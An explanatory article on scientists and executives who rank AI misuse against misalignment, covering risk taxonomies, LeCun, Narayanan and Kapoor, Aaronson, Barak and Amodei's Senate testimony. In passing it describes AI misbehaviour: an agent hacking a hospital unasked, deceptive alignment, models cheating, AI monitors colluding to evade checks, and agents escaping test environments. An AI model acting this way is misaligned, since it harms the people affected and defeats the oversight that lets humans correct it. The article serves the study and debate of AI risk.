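# Experts who consider AI misuse a greater danger than AI misalignment

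## What it means to rank misuse above misalignment

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a disaster in several ways, and much of the public argument since 2023 has been about two of them, misuse and misalignment. Misuse means that a person or organisation deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, and the system does as instructed. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. Some well-known scientists, company heads and security officials consider misuse the greater danger, while others consider misalignment greater and many decline to choose. The harms they have in mind are catastrophic, meaning national or global in scale, such as mass deaths. Some writers care mainly about existential risk, a narrower class that covers human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

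The same AI capability can cause harm through misuse or through misalignment. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself with tools such as a browser or a command line, is good enough at hacking to shut down a hospital's computer network. If it does so because an extortionist ordered it to, that is misuse. Now suppose a market research firm asks the same agent to collect as much data on treatment costs as it can by Friday. The agent finds the best data behind the hospital's login page, breaks in unasked, and shuts down the systems that stand in its way, which is misalignment. The patients suffer equally in both cases, but the intention to attack came from the extortionist in the first and from the agent in the second, so a defence would have to work at a different point. Refusing the extortionist's request or denying him an account would have stopped the first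 attack but not the second, because the research firm asked for nothing wrong.

Misuse and misalignment both cover small harms as well as large ones, and the dispute over which is the greater danger concerns the most severe. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for handling severe risks, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) count a chatbot that flatters its users by agreeing with them as a case of misalignment. They also include deceptive alignment, a far more serious case in which an AI system knowingly pursues a long-term goal that people do not share and deliberately disempowers them to reach it. That could end in loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop the system. So a person can accept that misalignment is common and still doubt that it will ever produce a catastrophe. Misuse also ranges widely in severity. According to Shah and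 colleagues, most of the cases publicly known in April 2025 involved things like political deepfakes and scam calls, which are far less severe than an engineered pandemic.

### Where the two dangers sit among the others

Both published schemes of AI risks include more than misuse and misalignment. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) groups sources of catastrophe into four types by cause. Malicious use is intentional, and the paper's first example is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoping to bring about the end of the world. The AI race is structural, because competition pushes countries and companies to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them, although this benefits nobody. Organisational risks are accidental, with Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle as precedents. Rogue AIs, the closest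 match to misalignment, are a risk internal to the technology. This category covers systems that optimise a flawed objective, drift away from their original goals, seek power or deceive their overseers.

Hendrycks and colleagues classify AI risks strictly by cause. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, an open-source project turned it into an agent called ChaosGPT and instructed it to "destroy humanity". ChaosGPT compiled some research on nuclear weapons and sent some tweets. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss it under malicious use, even though it sounds like a rogue AI, because people chose its goal.

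Shah and colleagues also have four areas, but they group risks by the kind of remedy each needs. In misuse the adversary is the user, while in misalignment it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Mistakes have no adversary. For example, an AI system running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from the interplay of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm to be significantly less likely from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, but they rank neither of those two above the other. They also call the areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and one objection to ranking misuse against misalignment is that the two merge.

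The schemes classify tyranny differently. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent. That definition excludes a dictator who commissions his own AI system, or a company that uses its own model against the public, and they list the lock-in of dictatorships among structural risks. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a regime that entrenches itself with AI as "top-down" misuse, in contrast to the "bottom-up" misuse of terrorists and other small groups. The second usage is better for comparing dangers, because a ruler who orders an AI system to crush his opponents is deliberately using it to cause harm, whoever built it.

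Misuse can be defined too broadly, though. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* also counts reckless deployment without adequate safeguards. Under that definition, a company's hasty release of a misaligned system would be misuse, and misuse would rank higher partly because it included some cases of misalignment. The International AI Safety Report 2026 divides the risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Possible loss of control falls under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability.

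### Destruction and the seizure of power

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, names two kinds of misuse. He asks the reader to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", 50 million strong and each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. If these geniuses work for whoever hires them, a terrorist can hire some too. Amodei calls this misuse for destruction, in which individuals, groups or states use AI to kill or destroy on a large scale. He calls the second kind misuse for seizing power, in which a dictator or a company owns the whole country of geniuses and the owner may use it to dominate everyone else.

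AI makes destruction easier by supplying skill to people who have the motive to kill but lack the expertise. It makes seizing power easier in a very different way, by supplying obedience. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse, and Amodei argues that AI-enabled autocracies would escape that limit. The report *AI-enabled coups* develops the same point by describing three things leaders could do. They could replace people with AI systems loyal to them alone, build hidden loyalties into systems that other institutions, including the military, then adopt, and keep the most capable systems for themselves. Exclusive access to those systems would help them plan the coup and do the other two things. According to the report, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects.

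Two people may both rank misuse first and oppose each other on almost every policy, because they fear different kinds of misuse. Someone who fears a home-made pandemic has reason to want few people to control the strongest models, while someone who fears a coup sees that concentration of control as the problem. A government worried about terrorism would put roughly the people best placed to stage a coup in charge of dangerous AI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that limiting powerful systems to a trusted minority might reduce terrorism, but could also pave the way for an entrenched totalitarian regime.

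### Five ways for a risk to come first

An expert who calls misuse a greater danger than misalignment may mean that misuse is more likely, more severe, nearer in time, better supported by present evidence, or more worth working on because more can be done about it.

Most listeners probably take the ranking to be about likelihood. But Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that expert opinion on loss of control varies widely, which makes its likelihood hard to rank. Ranking by severity can reverse the order. Humanity would recover from a biological attack that killed millions, whereas a hostile AI system beyond anyone's control might leave no survivors. A person can therefore consistently think misuse more likely and misalignment worse, and which danger is greater overall then depends on the estimates used. Severity does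 not always put misalignment first, however. Hendrycks and colleagues think engineered pandemics could be an existential threat, and they count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. Tom Davidson, introducing *AI-enabled coups*, suggests that one person taking over the world might be even worse than AI systems doing so.

In his evidence to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, Amodei ranked misuse above misalignment largely because it was closer in time. In the *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*, he divides risks into short-term ones such as bias and misinformation, medium-term ones from misuse, and long-term ones from the models themselves. He told the senators that the medium term posed the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons*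 (2023). That ranking combines imminence and severity but does not include likelihood, and he did not dismiss the long-term danger. A ranking based partly on imminence also holds only for a time, because the long-term risks get closer.

Whether there is present evidence for a risk is a separate question from how near the risk is, though the two often coincide. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give less priority to risks they class as speculative. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to them, disputes that category and, separately, the idea that insufficiently immediate risks need no preparation. History has many examples of people who wanted to kill on a large scale, so the case for misuse needs no forecast about motive, but it does need one about whether AI would help such people. Neither catastrophe had been demonstrated as of April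 2025, when Shah and colleagues judged that the leading models did not yet meaningfully help anyone to cause severe harm. For misalignment, they had examples of AI systems that had learned unintended goals, but none in which those goals had become long-term.

The last measure, how much can be done about a risk, depends partly on how many people are already working on it. Davidson calls AI-enabled coups "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected", and argues that work on preventing them would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. One reader objected that a human takeover might end the race that makes an AI takeover likely, so preventing it could increase the risk of the worse outcome. Davidson conceded that his claim assumed no such effect, but he did not think that measures against coups typically make AI takeover more likely.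 In the other direction, *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

An expert may also talk about one risk more than another because it is easier to address, even if they don't fear it more. Shah and colleagues, for example, call structural risks serious but leave them out of their plan, largely because an AI developer is badly placed to fix them.

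Two people can both say that they worry more about bad actors than about rogue AI and mean different things. One may expect bad actors to cause harm sooner, while the other considers rogue AI a fantasy. If an AI agent then attacked a real company without instructions, the first person would only have to expect rogue AI sooner than before, but the second would have to explain the attack away or give up part of the argument.

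### Sorting the statements

Statements that seem to put misuse first fall into three groups. In the first, the speaker explicitly ranks misuse above misalignment or loss of control, on a measure that is stated or clear from context. In the second, the speaker emphasizes misuse or mentions it first, but does not compare the two risks. In the third, the speaker denies one of the risks, typically by saying that AI systems will not seize control or that the chance is too small to plan for. Such a denial counts as ranking misuse first only if the speaker also believes that misuse could be catastrophic, and some people who dismiss AI takeover also dismiss AI-assisted pandemics.

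Many often-quoted statements belong to the middle group but tend to look like rankings out of context. In his 2026 essay, Amodei writes that biology is "by far the area I'm most worried about", but the sentence comes in a section that begins by supposing that the problem of AI autonomy has been solved. When he writes that we should worry "likely substantially more so" about the seizure of power, he is comparing it with misuse for destruction. On misalignment itself, he rejects the view that catastrophe is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, and still calls it a real risk. None of this puts misuse above misalignment. Quotations on the other side can mislead in the same way. Shah and colleagues introduce deceptive alignment as "the risk we are most concerned about", which sounds like a verdict on all AI risks, but the phrase appears in their discussion of misalignment and may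 well apply only there.

People also change their minds, so the date of a statement matters as much as its wording. What someone emphasized in 2023 is weak evidence of what they would rank first in late 2026.

| Group | What the speaker holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit ranking | Both dangers are real, and misuse comes first on a stated measure | Amodei to the Senate in 2023, on imminence and severity together |
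| Emphasis without a ranking | Misuse deserves attention; its place relative to misalignment stays open | Center on Long-Term Risk, which puts war first among misuse risks only |
| Denial of one risk | AI systems will not seize control, so any catastrophe must come from people | The view, which Amodei describes and rejects, that AI trained to obey cannot turn dangerous unprompted |

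## Machine learning researchers who doubt that AI will seize control

Many machine learning researchers doubt that AI will ever take control away from people. This doubt removes the main reason to rank misalignment above misuse, but it leaves open how bad misuse could get. Some of these researchers think people could use AI to kill on a large scale or to end a democracy. Others think only that criminals with AI are a more realistic threat than rogue machines, a much weaker claim that would hold even if neither ever caused a catastrophe.

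Yann LeCun, probably the most famous of the doubters, rejects the idea that AI will take control, but he does not rank misuse as the greater danger. He shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for pioneering deep learning, the technique behind current AI, and was chief AI scientist at Meta for years. In 2023 he told the BBC that machines would undoubtedly surpass human intelligence, though only after years or decades. Even then, Digital Trends reported, he found it "just preposterously ridiculous" that a superintelligent system would escape human control. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports his view alongside the fears of company heads. He repeated it to TIME in January 2024, and he has likened the fear of extinction to an "apocalyptic cult", according to TIME's profile *Yann LeCun*.

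By May 2026 LeCun had left Meta and was attacking predictions of both mass unemployment and extinction. Fortune (2026) reported that he called the warnings "extremely destructive" because some high school students had become depressed after reading them. He also told people not to listen to chief executives, who gain from making their products sound powerful. According to Axios' summary of his view in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), the real danger is that people make life-altering decisions because of exaggerated claims.

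LeCun has also played down an alarm about misuse. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose skill at finding software flaws caused wide concern, he attributed the "drama" to self-delusion, according to Telecom Live's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. He was responding to a security company, Aisle, which claimed that smaller and cheaper models could do much of the same analysis. If Aisle is right, Mythos is less special, but more people already have the means to attack. His remark is therefore little evidence of how dangerous AI-assisted hacking is.

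At the VivaTech trade fair in 2026, LeCun said there was "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through large language models, the text-trained systems behind current chatbots, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. This doesn't settle the question of control either, because it gives no reason why people would stay in control once another design reached that level.

### AI as an ordinary technology

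Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who give less priority to speculative risks, make a much fuller case in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They also count major technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal". By calling AI normal, they mean that it is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that it will change society over decades. They present this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

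Much of the case rests on slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a breakthrough in AI methods changes little until it is built into products and people use them. They had earlier compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple, decades-old statistical techniques. A major reason was safety, because it is hard to foresee how a complex model will behave in practice. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tests gave it information that would not be available when a prediction was needed.

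Adoption was also slower than headlines suggested where errors do less harm. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electric dynamos took nearly 40 years to raise measured productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their argument about control by distinguishing an AI system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is how far it can change the world. They accept that capability will probably increase indefinitely. They say people who fear superintelligence assume that a capable enough system will get power whatever anyone does, and so try to make sure it has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from acquiring that much power. Organisations can audit AI systems before use, monitor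 them during it, install circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and give each system access only to what its task requires. The two researchers expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work, mainly because a business has little use for AI it cannot control.

This plan would fail against a system that could outwit all its supervisors. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a system is unlikely, because they believe AI should be compared with people who also use AI. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be tested, and the second matters more for safety because a system that could persuade its supervisors to do anything would be very hard to contain.

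Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "(by far) the most speculative" of the risks they discuss. In the classic story, an AI system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world to get the materials. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how anyone would come to trust such a system with important decisions. If a robot told to quickly fetch paperclips ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before they let it run a factory. A cleverer system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. They acknowledge that some deception has already appeared in leading models, but regard it as an engineering problem and expect advances in AI to improve the detection of deception too.

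### Why attackers need a different answer

Slow adoption offers no such protection against misuse, because a criminal can try an AI system right away, without the years a hospital may take to decide whether to trust it. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point in a June 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who had accepted their view of the labour market but not of the risks. They explain that their case on misuse depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more in a given field.

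This also helps explain why, on the normal-technology view, concern about misuse seems better grounded than concern about misalignment. Institutional caution is supposed to expose a misaligned system early, but it does not stop a person who intends harm, so misuse requires other defenses.

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that protection against misuse cannot come mainly from the AI model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. Someone who plans to trick an employee into revealing a password might ask a model to collect public information about the employee, then to write a friendly and persuasive email. A marketing firm might ask for the same things. Allowing such requests would help the fraudster, but refusing them all would make the model of little use to honest people. Narayanan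 and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences "downstream", at the points where an attacker has to act. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The same reasoning applies to biology, where they want stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA and better tracking of dangerous materials. An attacker with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and the practical skill that laboratory workers learn by doing. How much AI reduces the need for that skill has to be measured, but defences like these would be useful whatever the result.

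On cybersecurity, Kapoor and Narayanan argue from history. For years, programs that anyone could download have found software flaws better than unaided people. These programs helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing. But when self-spreading malware first appeared, it completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI might upset that balance again, with schools, hospitals and power grids most exposed.

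They still oppose what they call extraordinary intervention. A measure is more extraordinary the more it acts on predicted rather than demonstrated harms, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. A rule that forbade a company to release a model because a stranger might misuse it could do all three. Controls on nuclear weapons worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck. The researchers estimate that models open to the public trail the best ones by a few months at most, partly because some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. So a government that seriously wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of reach would have to license models and restrict what researchers may share, then tighten the rules as the technology improved.

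The estimate of a few months also creates a problem for their own proposal. If dangerous abilities spread that quickly, hospitals and DNA suppliers must also prepare quickly, and they will need public money and coordination. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is bad at this. They say decades of accumulated vetoes and procedure have hobbled its capacity, and think this is why restricting a handful of AI companies looks so tempting. They therefore make a stronger case that better defences would work than that society will build them. The lessons of cybersecurity may also apply poorly to biology, since a company can patch its software after the first attack, but the first release of an engineered virus might be catastrophic.

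Narayanan and Kapoor consider misuse a better-supported danger than takeover and say it could be catastrophic, but they do not rank it first among AI risks. If AI is a normal technology, they write, systemic harms such as inequality, job losses, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule become "far more important" than the catastrophic risks. Some of those harms are also misuse. A government that uses AI for mass surveillance of its critics is misusing it to seize power, whereas a company that automates a job may intend no harm. The essay also leaves out military AI, so it does not assess some of the most destructive things a state could do.

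### The dispute over speculative risk

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect AI to begin a cycle of rapid self-improvement within two to ten years. In their reply to the 2025 essay, they first argue that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, although the boldest will set the pace of adoption. The sepsis tool needed a hospital's approval, but 76% of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, often without involving their institution. In the forecasters' scenario, the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company needs no outside approval to let a new model work on its successor, so the delays that protect a hospital may not exist where a misaligned system could do the most damage.

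They also doubt that careless systems fail early. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that a system which took its instructions too literally would fail less important tests. In 2025 the social media platform X updated its chatbot, apparently with an instruction to avoid political correctness. The problem showed up after the public release, when the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it for facts. The episode was far from a catastrophe, but it counts against the idea that companies reliably test their systems before release.

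In discussing AI control, the AI Futures Project contrasts ordinary computer security with espionage. A company can usually trust its own spam filter, but an intelligence agency has to check its staff's loyalty as well as lock its doors, because a hostile power may have recruited some of them. The group thinks good computer security will be enough for AI of roughly human ability but not for much more capable AI. It also argues that the idea of an offence-defence balance stops making sense if the defenders' AI is itself misaligned, because the AI systems on both sides might make a deal.

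The sharpest disagreement is about the word "speculative". Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when the true risk may be zero and research could show it. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Unless someone intervened, the asteroid was either on course to hit or not, so the 2% reflected what astronomers didn't yet know, and more measurements settled the question. An analyst's 10% estimate for nuclear war over the next decade mostly reflects a future that is still open, which no measurement can settle. They argue that catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk, like the asteroid, because it depends on assumptions about AI systems that research can examine.

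The AI Futures Project calls this distinction incoherent. Someone with complete knowledge of the future would also put the probability of nuclear war at 0% or 100%, and a fact that outsiders don't know, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, could settle much of that question. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war.

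The appeal to complete foreknowledge seems weaker than the group supposes. Narayanan and Kapoor are distinguishing between what people can and cannot find out in advance, and the asteroid does differ from the war in that respect. Misalignment, however, resembles both. Research may show whether a given way of training AI produces hidden goals, but companies have not yet chosen which methods they will use in ten years or how much they will let the resulting systems do.

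AI Futures raises a second objection, which would stand even if the distinction were sound. It accepts that many scares come to nothing, but argues that people who are very unsure about a danger should not act as if they were certain of safety. In early March 2020, some commentators thought the new coronavirus would become a pandemic because cases were growing exponentially. Others reasonably replied that this forecast relied on several unproven assumptions and that most alarming forecasts fail, but they were wrong about the pandemic. AI Futures also sees a double standard, because Narayanan and Kapoor list the erosion of trust between citizens among the harms that deserve more attention, even though nobody has a precise model of how AI will affect it.

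That last point seriously weakens the case for ranking risks by how speculative they are. But the practical disagreement is smaller than this suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor never say to neglect speculative risks, and their critics at AI Futures admit to having inferred that advice. Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to reduce uncertainty, as astronomers did with YR4. The two sides disagree about whether governments should restrict AI developers before the uncertainty is gone. The critics describe the pair as "maybe 75% allies", since both sides want transparency rules, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

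Calling misalignment speculative is therefore less useful for comparing it with misuse than it seems. The label supports the view that we know more about malicious people than about malicious machines. But a speculative risk can also be very large, and the label doesn't indicate how much harm either danger would do.

### Capable AI that mostly obeys

Other researchers expect AI to become extremely capable, perhaps soon, but still think people will be the main source of trouble. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, spent a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, which he discussed in an interview with Filan (2023). While there, he published a blog post in November 2022, *Reform AI Alignment*, in which he jokingly divided people who worry about AI into two denominations. The Orthodox, led by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, fear almost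 nothing except a misaligned AI agent that deceives people while it works to destroy them. Reform members, who included Aaronson, take that possibility seriously but worry "at least as much" about bad people using powerful AI as a weapon, a threat they expect to become existential much earlier.

Aaronson explicitly ranked the two dangers as causes of destruction on the largest scale. He expected misuse to come first, but said only that it was no smaller a worry overall. He also gave a reason for doubting a quick takeover: a hostile AI system would need a stable power supply, good connections to the physical world and probably some human allies, most of which human attackers already have.

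Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, replied in the comments on the post. He thought that people might be able to destroy the world with AI about a year before AI systems could deceive people and plan strategically on their own. He guessed that there was a 5% chance that people would do so during that year, and that the danger from misaligned AI was much higher. He could therefore accept that the danger from misuse would come first and still consider it the smaller one. A ten-year interval might well reverse this ranking, because a risk of 5% a year would add up to about 40%.

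In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, published in March 2023, Aaronson estimated about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He gave a far higher chance of an existential catastrophe of any kind in the coming century, including nuclear war and runaway climate change. He doubted that a mind could easily combine great intelligence with a trivial or monstrous goal, because education has tended to improve people's aims along with their abilities. But in September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of their test environments and AI had solved famous problems in mathematics, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes and that he himself had been wrong.

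Boaz Barak, a computer scientist affiliated with Harvard and OpenAI, initially held a view close to Aaronson's and has revised his reasons as AI has improved. In November 2022, Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that superior intelligence helps less the further ahead one has to plan. In weather forecasting, for example, a sophisticated model easily beats a simple one for tomorrow, but neither beats the seasonal average for a day far enough ahead. They found a hint of the same pattern in Swedish army test scores, where the heads of large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2, though the executives' job involves much longer plans. They also argued that an AI system scheming to take over would face people with powerful AI tools of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same comparison. Barak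 and Edelman treated human misuse as a separate and real danger but did not rank it against other dangers.

Barak gave another reason a few months later, in a comment on Aaronson's March 2023 post. He doubted that an AI system would obey perfectly until the right moment and then strike, because AI at the time did nothing perfectly. Both reasons depend on limits to what AI can do, so they weaken as those limits recede.

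### Bounded misalignment

By July 2026 Barak was basing his argument mainly on how AI systems fail. His essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, published on his blog Windows on Theory, admits that current models are sometimes dishonest, disobey instructions and cheat on tasks. But it argues that their failures stay related to the task, a pattern Barak calls "bounded misalignment". A model asked to do X may satisfy the letter of the request but miss its purpose, or try so hard to succeed that it breaks rules the user would obviously have wanted it to keep. It does not generally pretend to do X while secretly working towards an unrelated goal.

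If misalignment is bounded, AI can supervise AI. Suppose one model writes software and another checks it for sabotage. Both may do their jobs badly, but they share no secret goal, so the checker has no motive to cover for the writer, and more checks will help. As an invented example, if each checker catches 60% of failures and the checkers err independently, five of them miss only about 1%. If all the checkers collude with the writer, they catch nothing, however many there are. Bounded misalignment also means that stronger models are no less trustworthy than weaker ones, so the supervisor can be at least as capable as the system it watches.

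The checkers would not be fully independent, even if all of them were loyal. Models that share training may share blind spots, in which case the fifth checker will tend to miss what the first four missed. Barak proposes varying the monitors' instructions, which would help somewhat.

Barak does not define the idea precisely or promise that it will hold for more capable systems. His main evidence that it might is that current models are already very capable and still don't seem to scheme. An OpenAI model had recently refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and even a summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages. Barak concludes that the model can carry out long-term plans. By the standard of his 2022 essay, though, a proof is a short-term product, because anyone competent can judge it on its own merits as soon as it is finished. A long proof shows that a model can reason at length, but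 it is weaker evidence about whether a model that could plan for years among rival people and institutions would still have no plans of its own.

Some people think models already scheme and hide it too well for anyone to notice. Barak takes this worry seriously and wants monitoring throughout training, so that researchers have a chance to catch scheming before a model becomes good at it. He also warns that even bounded misalignment could do great harm once AI systems help to build their successors. He thinks of the amount of misalignment as changing continuously as each system shapes the next. He would find it a remarkable coincidence if the amount stayed exactly the same, so he expects it either to shrink or to grow with each improvement. He believes developers can make it shrink with enough effort and investment, without new discoveries, but says this remains to be seen.

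### Defenders, and the people who control AI

Barak counts misuse among the possible catastrophes, but he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. Much software is insecure because companies earn more from new features than from bug fixes, and customers often bear the cost of a break-in. If AI makes programming almost free, companies will no longer have to choose between the two. AI agents could also do the tedious work that hospitals and city halls neglect, such as installing updates and watching the network at night. In the longer term, AI might make it practical to prove mathematically that complicated software meets its specification. Attackers may still do better for a while because they tend to adopt new tools sooner, so Barak wants companies and governments to give defenders a head start.

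He is less sure about biology, where he has no clear sense of which side gains. Many people may be able to get the materials and equipment for a biological weapon and lack only the knowledge, so this is the attack that AI could help with most. Since open-weight models keep improving, he sees a model's refusal to answer dangerous questions as a way to delay attacks. He would use the delay to build up early detection of viruses, rapid vaccine production and the screening of DNA orders. Monitoring can also deter people whom a refusal would not. A North Korean intelligence officer risks nothing by asking an American model for help if it can only decline, but he may reconsider if the request could expose the whole plan.

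Still, misuse is not Barak's first concern. If the arrival of very advanced AI goes badly, he guesses that there will be no single cause, an outcome he calls a "hot mess". In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and then a terrorist group uses it in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and withdraws new models from general use. The best systems then work only in secret, on national security and AI research, and some of them occasionally act in the outside world without permission. China starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first. Misuse and misalignment both contribute to this outcome, and neither would have been enough alone.

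Barak says he is "particularly concerned" about concentrated power, whether AI or a small group of unelected people holds it. Like Amodei, he worries that AI would obey orders that people might refuse, for example if a government sent AI tax inspectors after its opponents. That same obedience makes a takeover by AI seem unlikely. Anthropic tries to train its models to refuse to take part in illegitimate grabs for power. Barak shares the aim but thinks relying on such refusals is doomed to fail. A model working inside a classified system can't read the news or talk to people outside it, so it may be unable to tell what its work is for. He also doesn't want AI systems to decide for themselves when to leak state secrets.

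Barak would rather give powerful AI to the people who check on governments, including legislators, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens. An AI monitor could read far more documents than any human inspector, and a government could let it see more secrets because its operators can erase its memory afterwards. This is partly why he resists proposals to restrict the best models to a few trusted users. He accepts some restrictions if they are narrow and address measurable risks.

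## Dario Amodei's argument about biological weapons, 2023 to early 2026

Barak is unsure who gains from AI in biology. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic makes the Claude models, has argued since 2023 that attackers will gain and that the danger is close. He made this argument to the US Senate in July 2023 and set it out in full in his January 2026 essay. The argument changed little over that period, but the weight he gave it relative to his other worries changed.

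### The Senate testimony

The three witnesses at the Senate hearing on 25 July 2023 stressed different dangers. Amodei talked about biology in his opening remarks. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Yoshua Bengio called loss of control of superhuman AI more concerning than discrimination or disinformation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said he had spent most of the previous decade on the problem of control.

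Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted the risks by when he expected them. The medium-term risks, two to three years away, were that AI might become good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction, and that the balance of power between nations would shift. The long-term risks came from AI systems that act with growing autonomy and become hard to control, and they extended to a threat to humanity as a whole. The long-term group also included misuse of those systems, so his groups match misuse and misalignment only roughly.

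Amodei based his forecast about biology on six months of work with biosecurity experts. They had looked at the whole process of a biological attack and found that some steps depend on knowledge not found on Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would fill in all of them, unless developers added safeguards. Many more people could then attempt a large-scale attack. Under questioning, he named 2025 and 2026 as the years to prepare for, and saw some chance that the danger would arrive in 2024.

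He based the timing on how fast AI was improving. By his figures, the number of chips used to train a model grew two- to fivefold a year, chip speed doubled every one to two years, and the efficiency of the algorithms roughly doubled every year. Together, these amount to growth of about 6 to 20 times a year. That rate doesn't show when a model will master any particular step of an attack, so Amodei relied on how successive models had done in Anthropic's tests. A week later he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the models usually failed at the key steps, sometimes succeeded, and sometimes made things up even then, which was "the thing that's keeping us safe". He had watched earlier models pick up skills such as arithmetic, and he believed he was seeing the same thing again. For security reasons, he gave the senators only a coarse account of the tests, so they had to take the trend largely on trust.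 He was also less firm about the forecast in the interview, saying it was not certain and "could be 50-50".

Amodei asked Congress to make new models pass safety tests before release. He said misuse in areas such as biology and hacking should have "top priority in testing due to the mix of imminence and severity", and that the tests "could" also measure whether an AI system was able to escape control. He thought the long-term risks were too abstract and distant for policy to address directly, and suggested that work on nearer-term risks would serve as practice.

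Amodei's ranking depends more on how soon each danger might arrive than on how severe it would be. He did not claim that a biological attack would be worse than losing control of AI, and he had signed a public statement that the long-term risks were a challenge humanity should not neglect. He also did not place the two dangers far apart in time. He told the senators that the dangers from truly autonomous models were more than two to three years off, but perhaps not "a whole lot more".

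The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked Amodei whether misuse or misalignment would look like the bigger problem in 30 years. Amodei said he was worried about both. He reasoned that if a model could take over the world by itself, a small group that controlled it could use it to do the same, so the consequences would be similar in scale. Patel pointed out that more pessimistic people would call this optimistic, because it assumes that somebody has learned to make such a model obey. Amodei replied that any plan that ends well has to solve both problems, however hard alignment turns out to be, which is a good reason to address misuse but not to rank it above misalignment.

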